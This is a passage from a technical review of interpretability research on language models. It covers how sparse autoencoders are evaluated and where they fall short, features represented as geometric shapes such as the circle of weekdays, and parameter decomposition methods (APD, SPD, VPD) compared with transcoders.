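| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Trained SAEs may still learn something. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its similarity to an initially perpendicular direction from 0 to 0.6. The third baseline can learn a good deal by adjusting 73,728 latents in this way. But whatever else full training learns barely improves scores on the standard tests, so a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

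A test with known features supports the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all very common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. BatchTopK is a variant that limits the total number of active units across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token.

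So TopK did best where researchers could check the answer, although it is one of the less stable types across seeds, which means stability and accuracy are evidently different. Its success also depended on Korznikov and colleagues setting the number of active latents to the true average of 20, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another synthetic experiment, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 active latents to 50.

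### What the encoder misses

Some failures have a simpler cause. For a given dictionary, one can find the best sparse code for an activation by solving an optimisation problem, and do this again for every new activation. An SAE's encoder is a shortcut that produces a code in a single step. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised sparse coding, since the cost of training the encoder once replaces the cost of solving each problem separately. The amortisation gap is the price of this shortcut:

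average loss with the encoder's codes − average loss with the best possible codes

The three arrows show why more training cannot always close the gap. The first latent should equal 1 when its feature is active, whether alone, at (1, 0), or with the second or third feature, at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). It should equal 0 at (0, 0), where no feature is active. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus an offset. If this is 1 at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), it is also 1 halfway between them, at (0.5, 0). If it is 1 at both (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), it is also 1 at (0, 0). So no encoder of this form can get all four cases right, but an optimiser that finds the smallest code that rebuilds each point does.

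*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* raised the issue in 2024, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested whether more data would help. It used 100 artificial variables, with 10 active at a time, compressed into 47 dimensions. A method that learns a dictionary and then optimises the code for each input scored about 0.5 with few examples and about 0.98 with 1,000, where 1 is perfect recovery. However much data they had, SAEs did not close the gap, and their codes did worse than simple linear probes on a later prediction task. Good sparse codes existed in this experiment but the encoder missed them, so an SAE's failure does not show that the model lacks sparse features.

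However, a better encoder would not solve everything. In the example with "short", the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss even if every code is optimal, so the objective causes the absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that codes closer to the optimum are not necessarily the linguistic features a researcher is looking for.

### SAE evaluation in October 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in October 2026 and concluded that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating different claims as one. These claims are that an SAE recovers a known structure, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that the latents take part in the computation the model actually uses, and that they help with a task. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Even a successful intervention can be misleading, as in one case they discuss where researchers patched a direction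 and changed the model's answer, but through a pathway the model had not previously been using.

In the same month, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed five criteria for a dictionary. Each concept should have one latent, each latent should stand for one concept, the dictionary should cover all relevant concepts, no latent should go unused, and few should be active at once. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, with particular attention to the latents that account for most of the activation. Most evaluations weight every latent equally, although in dictionaries of thousands, the ten latents that fire most often typically make up 7.8% of the activation on an input.

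For each sampled latent, a language model read its description and ranked three passages by how strongly the latent should fire on them. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE. But it is a problem for anyone who traces circuits with SAEs, because the latents that contribute most to an explanation are slightly less likely to have a clear meaning.

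The dominant latents also typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent. Near-duplicates can arise from what Zhang and Wang call sharding, where several latents write almost the same direction in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively and coincided only 7 times, yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Where neither latent was active, adding either direction to the model made "aim" more likely by about the same amount. An SAE with sharded latents looks sparse and has few unused latents, but its dictionary contains fewer distinct directions than its size suggests.

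These criteria are defined by the concepts people want to explain, so a dictionary could satisfy all five and still divide the model's computation in the wrong places. Zhang and Wang call the criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

### Better dictionaries, and whether they must be unique

Newer designs reduce some of these problems. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs that each explained 90% of the variance and found that 12% of TopK latents were unstable, compared with 4% of JumpReLU latents. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but their reconstructions were worse. With more training, the unstable share of TopK latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

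They also collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard SAE and remained competitive on a common benchmark. This is good evidence that a dictionary can be both stable and accurate, although nobody has shown that a single training run can produce one.

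Hierarchical designs have had more mixed results. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, recovered somewhat more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones. Chanin and colleagues hoped that extensions of meta-SAEs would reduce absorption, but left this to future work.

The other reply is that a useful description doesn't have to be unique. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". A researcher could use either of the two sets of arrows in the plane to describe and change the same activations. Likewise, the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" remains good evidence about what the model does, even if another dictionary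 would describe the state differently. This reply leaves open whether SAEs beat simpler tools at such jobs. Circuits and algorithms may also have several equally good descriptions.

This reply works for claims about what a latent does, but not for claims that a list of latents is complete. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope of one day listing all of a model's features and using the list to check that the model will never lie. As they compared more SAEs, the share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend holds, combining a handful of SAEs would not complete the list.

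## The view that the basic units are geometric shapes rather than single directions

Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained from different seeds often represent the same region of activation space with different directions. One explanation is that the model's activations form a curved shape in that region, which each SAE divides differently. The standard example of such a shape is the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week.

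### A week on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and put day n at the point

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart, so going two days ahead is a rotation of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. This rotation takes Monday, at (1, 0), to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97). It also takes Saturday, at 257.1 degrees, to 360 degrees, which is Monday again, so no special rule is needed for the end of the week.

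Neither coordinate means much alone. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher who looked only at that direction would find a unit that responds most to Monday and somewhat less to the days on either side. An SAE could instead identify the day correctly by giving each day its own latent. But a list of seven latents doesn't record that Monday is next to Tuesday and not Thursday, so "add two days" becomes a table of seven unrelated replacements.

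The order of the days also matters for steering a model. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no day is represented. Moving around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

A pair of unrelated features also occupies two dimensions, so researchers need a way to tell it apart from a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, while breeds of dog are never active together if each dog has only one breed. The circle of days is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because at most two days share a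 first coordinate under any rotation, so knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. The circle also can't be split into parts that are never active together, because no direction has most of the days at zero.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. They grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions, then scored the shape that each cluster reconstructed. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each reconstructed a circle that no single latent contained.

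Researchers tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, so having the shape is not enough to answer them reliably. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the two larger models. They trained a linear probe to find the plane in which the activations for the days form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position within that plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended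 on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day that the model later uses. It doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating, because a model could read the day off the circle and compute the sum another way.

### Six months after August is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than calculating with its circle of months. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do calculate with such circles, so it was natural to expect that Llama would too.

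They first found that the model combines the month with the number of months at the last token of the question, in layer 18. Their probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

Next they swapped activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. When they copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model write 14. Swaps in this direction worked in over 60% of cases, counting those in which it wrote 114, and never produced a month. Even when the model had answered the original question about months wrongly, 63% of these swaps produced the correct sum.

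Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's MLP, do most of the work. Ablating them cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the MLP only cut it to 86%. These neurons do work with circles, but the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers instead of every 12. On a circle with period T, the number n is n/T of a full turn from the start:

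| Period | Position of 14 | Other numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19 |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 252° | 34, 54, 74 |

Each period has its own group of neurons. Each neuron adds an arrow to the circle for its period, and the arrows together point to the position of the sum. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and ablating only these two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity.

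Geometry therefore explains this computation well, but the geometry involved is different from the circle visible in the months. Similar circles can arise from statistical regularities in the training text, whether or not the model calculates with them. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Their result is compatible with the interventions on Mistral and Llama 3, since a circle could represent the month until the model converts it into a number.

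### How an SAE can represent a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask what an SAE does with such a shape, which they call a manifold. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, each on its own manifold:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, the function fᵢ maps it into activation space, and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this assumption, features still add together but need not be one-dimensional, a claim Olah had also been willing to give up.

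By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold to within ε if there is a fixed set S of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, such that for every point x on it

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and Dᵢ is its decoder direction. A single angle fixes a position on a circle, but the circle occupies a plane, so the set may contain two latents. This is slightly too strict for an ordinary SAE. Its latents can't be negative, so two of them reach only the wedge between their arrows. Unless a constant offset moves the circle into that wedge, the SAE needs at least three arrows, such as the ones 120 degrees apart in the earlier example of superposition.

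Capture represents a manifold globally, while tiling represents it locally, with different latents covering different parts of the curve. Adding latents can make a tiling arbitrarily accurate. Suppose an SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and it uses only the nearest one for each point. Its worst error is sin(180°/n), which is 0.43 for 7 latents and 0.05 for 63. Three latents could reconstruct every point exactly, but most points would need two active latents, which incur a higher sparsity penalty than a single latent aligned with the point. The sparsity penalty therefore favors tiling when the SAE has spare dictionary entries.

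Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling, shattering and dilution:

| | Latents for the manifold | Active at one point | Relation between two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Few | All of them | Active together |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many | Several, overlapping with those of nearby points | Mixed |

They trained SAEs of five types on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. As they allowed more latents to contribute, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the curve for years, some latents fired for years with a particular last digit, and others responded to the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, gives the example of temperature. A latent for cold weather fires at one end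 of the curve and a latent for extreme heat at the other.

One objection is that the curve is unnecessary if many directions can approximate it. Bhalla and colleagues partly agree, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. But the SAE's dictionary doesn't show which latents belong together, so a researcher who reads them one at a time will miss the shape.

They tried to recover the groups from how the latents fire. Write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The Ising model, which comes from physics, assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

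exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. J_ij is positive if two latents fire together more often than the rest of the pattern would explain, and negative if they do so less often. Latents with strong couplings of either sign probably belong to the same manifold. In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, while similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. On a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown one for measurement error in scientific writing.

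Bhalla and colleagues call this a workaround, because the method is only as good as the tiling it starts from. They want future methods to use geometric objects, as well as directions, as the basic units of interpretability. Goodfire says SAEs remain useful as long as researchers keep their limits in mind, and that it is developing designs to find manifolds directly.

### Each SAE assumes a geometry

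Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that switching to a different type of SAE doesn't avoid the problem. They show that many encoders compute a weighted sum for each latent and then move the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. For a ReLU SAE, the set contains all codes without negative entries. For a TopK SAE, it contains only those with at most k positive entries. The permitted set limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire, so the latent can match a concept only if the concept's activations have a suitable shape. They call this the duality between SAEs and concept geometry.

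A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can pick out Monday from the circle of days, since a straight line can cut off one point of a ring. But no straight line could isolate a separate concept in the middle of the ring. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires depends on how active the other latents are. This makes the regions where latents fire more flexible, so they can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

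Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents perfectly identified a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but they scored below about 0.5 out of 1 on a cluster that no line could separate. Another dataset had five clusters occupying from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

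They also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limitations. It describes an activation by its nearest landmarks from a learned set, giving each a weight so that the weights add up to 1. SpaDE perfectly identified both kinds of cluster in the first test. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, its best latents matched image categories more closely than those of the other SAEs.

But SpaDE also makes a geometric assumption, that concepts are far apart, and Hindupur and colleagues tested it only on concepts that exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues show that this is a problem when concepts combine. If an activation is the sum of a day and a temperature, a landmark near it stands for the combination, such as a cold Monday. Covering seven days and ten temperatures would therefore take 70 landmarks, while a dictionary of directions could use 17 latents and add them. In their experiments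 on Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard types. Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any single design is best for every purpose unless it builds in what is known about the data.

### The order of the words

Standard SAEs also ignore the order of the text. Their loss is a sum over tokens, each treated separately, so shuffling the activations before training would leave it unchanged. Yet a passage can stay on one topic for hundreds of words, and the activation at one word depends on what came before it. The loss doesn't favor a latent that stays active throughout the passage over a series of latents that are each active for part of it. TopK SAEs also use the same number of latents for every token, though the first word of a document seems unlikely to need as many as the thousandth.

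Bhalla and colleagues mention two recent methods, one called temporal sparse autoencoders, that build temporal information into the dictionary. Both can recover features that are more abstract and persist over time. If the methods work well, some structure that looks like a missing shape at a single token may turn out to be a simple feature that changes slowly.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle representing the days of the week is the basic unit, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues thought they might represent time. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday.

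In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes. Earlier researchers had steered at such a late layer, and Gupta and colleagues think this is why the ring had looked continuous.

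The shifts for early and late times replicated, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle of days changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside that circle.

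Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps in the ring either. With a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered widely, but most of the scatter came from the context moving all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared movement, seven separate clusters remained.

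This weakens the case for the best-known manifold. If the model represents the weekdays as seven states with nothing in between, an SAE with one latent per day misses only their arrangement. Gupta and colleagues do not dismiss that arrangement as meaningless. They also note that part of the staircase comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and that days may be an unusually bad test of continuity because there are only seven. Colour or temperature would be a fairer test. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the temperature curve at layer 19, the model's descriptions changed smoothly from cold to hot. Nobody has yet put that curve through the tests that the weekdays failed.

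### Where one shape ends

Directions are easy to count, but it is much harder to say how many shapes there are and where each one ends. Engels and colleagues found that the circle for days of the week in GPT-2 is better described as a cone, because its radius varies with the strength of the activation. One could count that strength as part of the same feature or as a separate one. Bhalla and colleagues count the years as a single helix, but their SAEs learned latents for the last digit and for the decade, which someone else might count as two features.

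The definition of reducibility was meant to settle such cases, but in practice it produces a score for how reducible a feature is, which Engels and colleagues concede is "possibly subjective". The score depends only on the distribution of activations, not on how the model uses them, so the same model could seem to have different features on different text datasets. Bhalla and colleagues write that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether real representations satisfy the mathematical definition.

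The clearest boundaries between shapes so far come from the model's computation. Feucht and colleagues could count the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 as three shapes rather than one without judging by eye, because the 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and the groups write in perpendicular directions. That division is in the model's weights, which an SAE trained on activations does not use.

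## The view that the basic units are mechanisms in the parameters

Activations come from a network's weights acting on particular inputs, so structure in the activations may come from either. Suppose a network receives sunlight intensity and temperature as inputs, but its later layers use only the temperature. Temperature lags behind sunlight, so the two trace a loop when plotted against each other over a day. A researcher studying the activations will find this loop, even though the network doesn't use it. The weights are the same for every input and determine how the network processes it. Proponents of parameter decomposition therefore look for the basic units in the weights, and call them mechanisms.

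In 2025, critics of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) argued that an SAE's loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. The SAE can therefore learn latents for structure that the model does not use, or divide the structure that the model does use in the wrong places. It might split even a quantity as simple as the square of a number into five or ten latents. The interpretable latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks illustrate the first problem.

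Defenders replied that a dictionary can divide concepts differently from the model and still be useful. If it has latents for red squares and red circles but none for red, a researcher can recover the effect of red by combining their effects on later layers. The critics answered that the same defence works for raw neurons, which describe the activations without any error. They argued that people want a decomposition in order to learn which combinations matter to the model, and that anyone who has to consult the later layers to find out has conceded that activations alone are not enough. This answer is convincing against methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, but weaker against transcoders, which imitate a step of the computation. It also does not address the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California".

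### More circuits than neurons

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stores features and reads them back. A real network also has to compute with its features, and the theory of computation in superposition is about how it can do this when the features overlap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) discusses theoretical models in which a network can contain more circuits than neurons if it uses only some of the circuits on any one input.

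The idle circuits share neurons with the active ones, so they add noise to the result. The scheme works because the noise from different circuits is uncorrelated and mostly cancels. If N idle circuits each add either ε or −ε, with independent and equally likely signs, the typical size of the total is

ε√N

and not εN. With 10,000 idle circuits and ε = 0.001, the total is about 0.1, which would hardly disturb a signal of size 1.

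If networks compute like this, neurons are the wrong units, because each one takes part in many circuits, and a good method must be able to find more parts than there are neurons. But removing the 5,000 or so circuits with negative noise while keeping the others would break the cancellation and raise the total noise from 0.1 to about 5. This is a problem for parameter decomposition, which tests its parts by removing them.

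### Taking a small matrix apart

The weights between two layers form a matrix, and the simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It measures how far the input lies along one direction, v, and writes that amount along one output direction, u. Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces, called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The last term, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for circuits in superposition.

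A two-by-two matrix with 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second. One natural decomposition has a subcomponent A that does the doubling and a subcomponent B that does the tripling. For the input (1, 0), A produces the entire output, (2, 0), and B contributes nothing.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 1 means that removing it would change the network's output, and 0 means that researchers can remove any fraction of it without effect. Here A has importance 1 and B has importance 0. To test such values, researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number called a mask:

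W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A's mask has to be 1, while B's can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output is (2, 0) in every case. If A's importance were wrongly set to 0.5, its mask could also be 0.5, which would shrink the output to (1, 0). The training loss penalises this error. It also includes a minimality loss, Σ|g_c|ᵖ with p > 0, because otherwise training could give every subcomponent an importance of 1. The minimality loss is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), which needs both A and B.

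The same matrix has other decompositions. In one of them, C computes x + 1.5y from the input (x, y) and writes the result to both outputs. D computes x − 1.5y, writes it to the first output and writes its negative to the second. C and D also have rank one and add up to the matrix.

| Input | Output | Needed from A and B | Needed from C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | A | Both |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | B | Both |
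| (3, 2) | (6, 6) | Both | C |
| (3, −2) | (6, −6) | Both | D |

The minimality loss favours A and B if the data consist of inputs like the first two, and C and D if they consist of inputs like the last two. Parameter decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, although its parts must always add up to the weights.

Letting the masks take any permitted combination of values exposes bad decompositions that a simpler test would accept. Suppose we add a subcomponent E, designed for the input (1, 1), which averages the two coordinates and writes twice that average to the first output and three times it to the second. A leftover of −E keeps the sum right. If we mark only E as important on (1, 1), the minimality loss falls from 2 to 1, and the output is still correct with everything else removed. But A and B now count as unimportant, so the masks may leave them on while removing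 the leftover. The output is then (4, 6), twice what it should be. A test that always removed every unimportant part would miss this error. It would even accept a decomposition with one specially designed part for each training example, which would be a lookup table and explain nothing about the network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* formally defines "mechanism" along these lines. A network's mechanisms are parts that add up to its parameters, chosen so that each part is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible on any input. A mechanism may consist of several subcomponents, possibly in different layers.

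### Why shorter descriptions are supposed to be better

These requirements come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of the data is the shortest. Researchers use SAEs to find short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition to find short descriptions of the parameters that the network needs on each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues use the principle explicitly to decide which subcomponents belong together in one mechanism. They minimise

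Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is needed, and rᵢ is its total rank, which is roughly the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one of the k groups. The other term is a penalty on the group's size, weighted by α, which the researchers choose.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two subcomponents are each needed on 100 tokens. Ignoring the tiny change in k, the costs are:

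| Tokens that need both | Cost if separate | Cost if merged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,000 + 200α |
| 50 | 2,000 + 200α | 1,500 + 300α |
| 0 | 2,000 + 200α | 2,000 + 400α |

Merging the two is worthwhile if they always occur together, but not if they never do. In the middle case, where they sometimes occur together, merging is worthwhile only if α is below 5, so the number of mechanisms in a network depends partly on the researchers' choice of α.

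A rank-one subcomponent can also contain two unrelated circuits that the network uses on different inputs. The minimality loss doesn't separate them, because it penalizes one subcomponent needed on 100 tokens as much as two needed on 50 tokens each. The newest method therefore adds a penalty of roughly s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent needed on s tokens, which comes to 666 for the single subcomponent and 567 for the pair. The reasoning is that a subcomponent used more often has to be specified more precisely, which takes more bits.

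### From APD to VPD

In the first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each component spanned the whole network and took as much memory as the network. For each input, APD estimated every component's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then kept the k most important components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that gradients are often a poor guide to a component's causal importance. APD also found the right mechanisms in toy models only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose k in advance, though they could not know the right value for a real model.

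Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), introduced rank-one subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD also replaced gradients with ablation. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, and random masks test the predictions. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy models used to test APD, and in two harder ones where APD had failed. Other work applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2.

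When the developers moved on to whole language models, random masks were too weak a test. A random mask is very unlikely to pick the most damaging combination, just as removing circuits at random is very unlikely to remove exactly the 5,000 with negative noise. After training with only random masks, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks and found some that made the reconstruction worse than random.

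Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains against an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the masks of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the resulting error. The loss still includes random masks, so that training does not focus on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

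An adversary can also be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, it could select only the noise with one sign and make a correct decomposition fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to exploit systematic flaws that affect many inputs, because these would spoil practical uses. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology wants its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. The researchers therefore make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They do not know how robust to an adversary a decomposition should be.

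### A language model with 67 million parameters

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, reports the first use of parameter decomposition on a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. Sharkey, who had suggested that parameter decomposition might lead to a third wave, is one of the method's developers.

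The developers gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, and it used about 10,000 of them. An average token needs 205 of those, or 2.1%. To see how much of the model the subcomponents capture, they measured how well the model predicts text when they keep only some of them. They also worked out how far through its original training the model had predicted text equally well.

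| What stays in the model | Loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together almost reproduce the model, but with only the few that VPD marks as important on each token, the model performs only as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Earlier researchers who replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents reported a corresponding figure of 10%, but the two results are hard to compare because GPT-4 is much larger and VPD replaced every layer.

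The adversary does much more damage. The developers measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the two agree. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps to improve its masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a lot. The developers suspect a better decomposition could resist the adversary for many more steps.

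### Comparison with transcoders

The developers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. For a given number of active parts, VPD predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, under all three ways the developers counted active parts. But the usual training teaches transcoders to rebuild activations, while VPD learns to preserve the final output.

VPD's advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained to preserve the final output. The best of them beat VPD under the conditions they had trained for. Some were trained to replace each MLP while receiving the original model's activations, and these raised the loss by as little as 0.18. The same kind of transcoder raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer's input included the errors of the replaced layers before it. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. Transcoders trained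 on one layer at a time were more robust, but still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

This is the best evidence in the comparison that VPD stays closer to the model's own computation. A part that faithfully copied an MLP would work about equally well under both conditions. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The developers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use and the reconstruction quality stayed about the same. With transcoders, a larger dictionary led to more latents in use. The developers also checked for splitting directly by comparing two dictionaries, one eight times the size of the other. They found that 57.0% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder closely resembled more than one latent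 in the large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

The second comparison is weaker evidence against feature splitting than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents only weakly resemble those of other VPD runs. Few of them could have had several close matches even if VPD did split features. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence, and it agrees with the argument from masks, since subcomponents tailored to a few inputs would interfere with others.

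VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the developers discarded importances below 0.1. The developers tested this by showing a language model several passages on which a subcomponent or latent was active and one on which it was not, and asking it to find the odd one out.

### Attention

Attention gave transcoders particular trouble, and parameter decomposition treats its weights like any others. Recall that an attention head's score for two tokens is x_qᵀ M x_k. The matrix M is the product of a query matrix, which reads the current token, and a key matrix, which reads the earlier one. Once VPD has divided both into subcomponents, the score for a head becomes

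Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_q)(u_c · u′_d)(v′_d · x_k)

where c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly each subcomponent responds to its token. The weights fix the middle factor for each head, apart from an adjustment for the distance between the tokens. In the model's second layer there are only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, so at most 720 pairs need an explanation, and the list is the same for every text.

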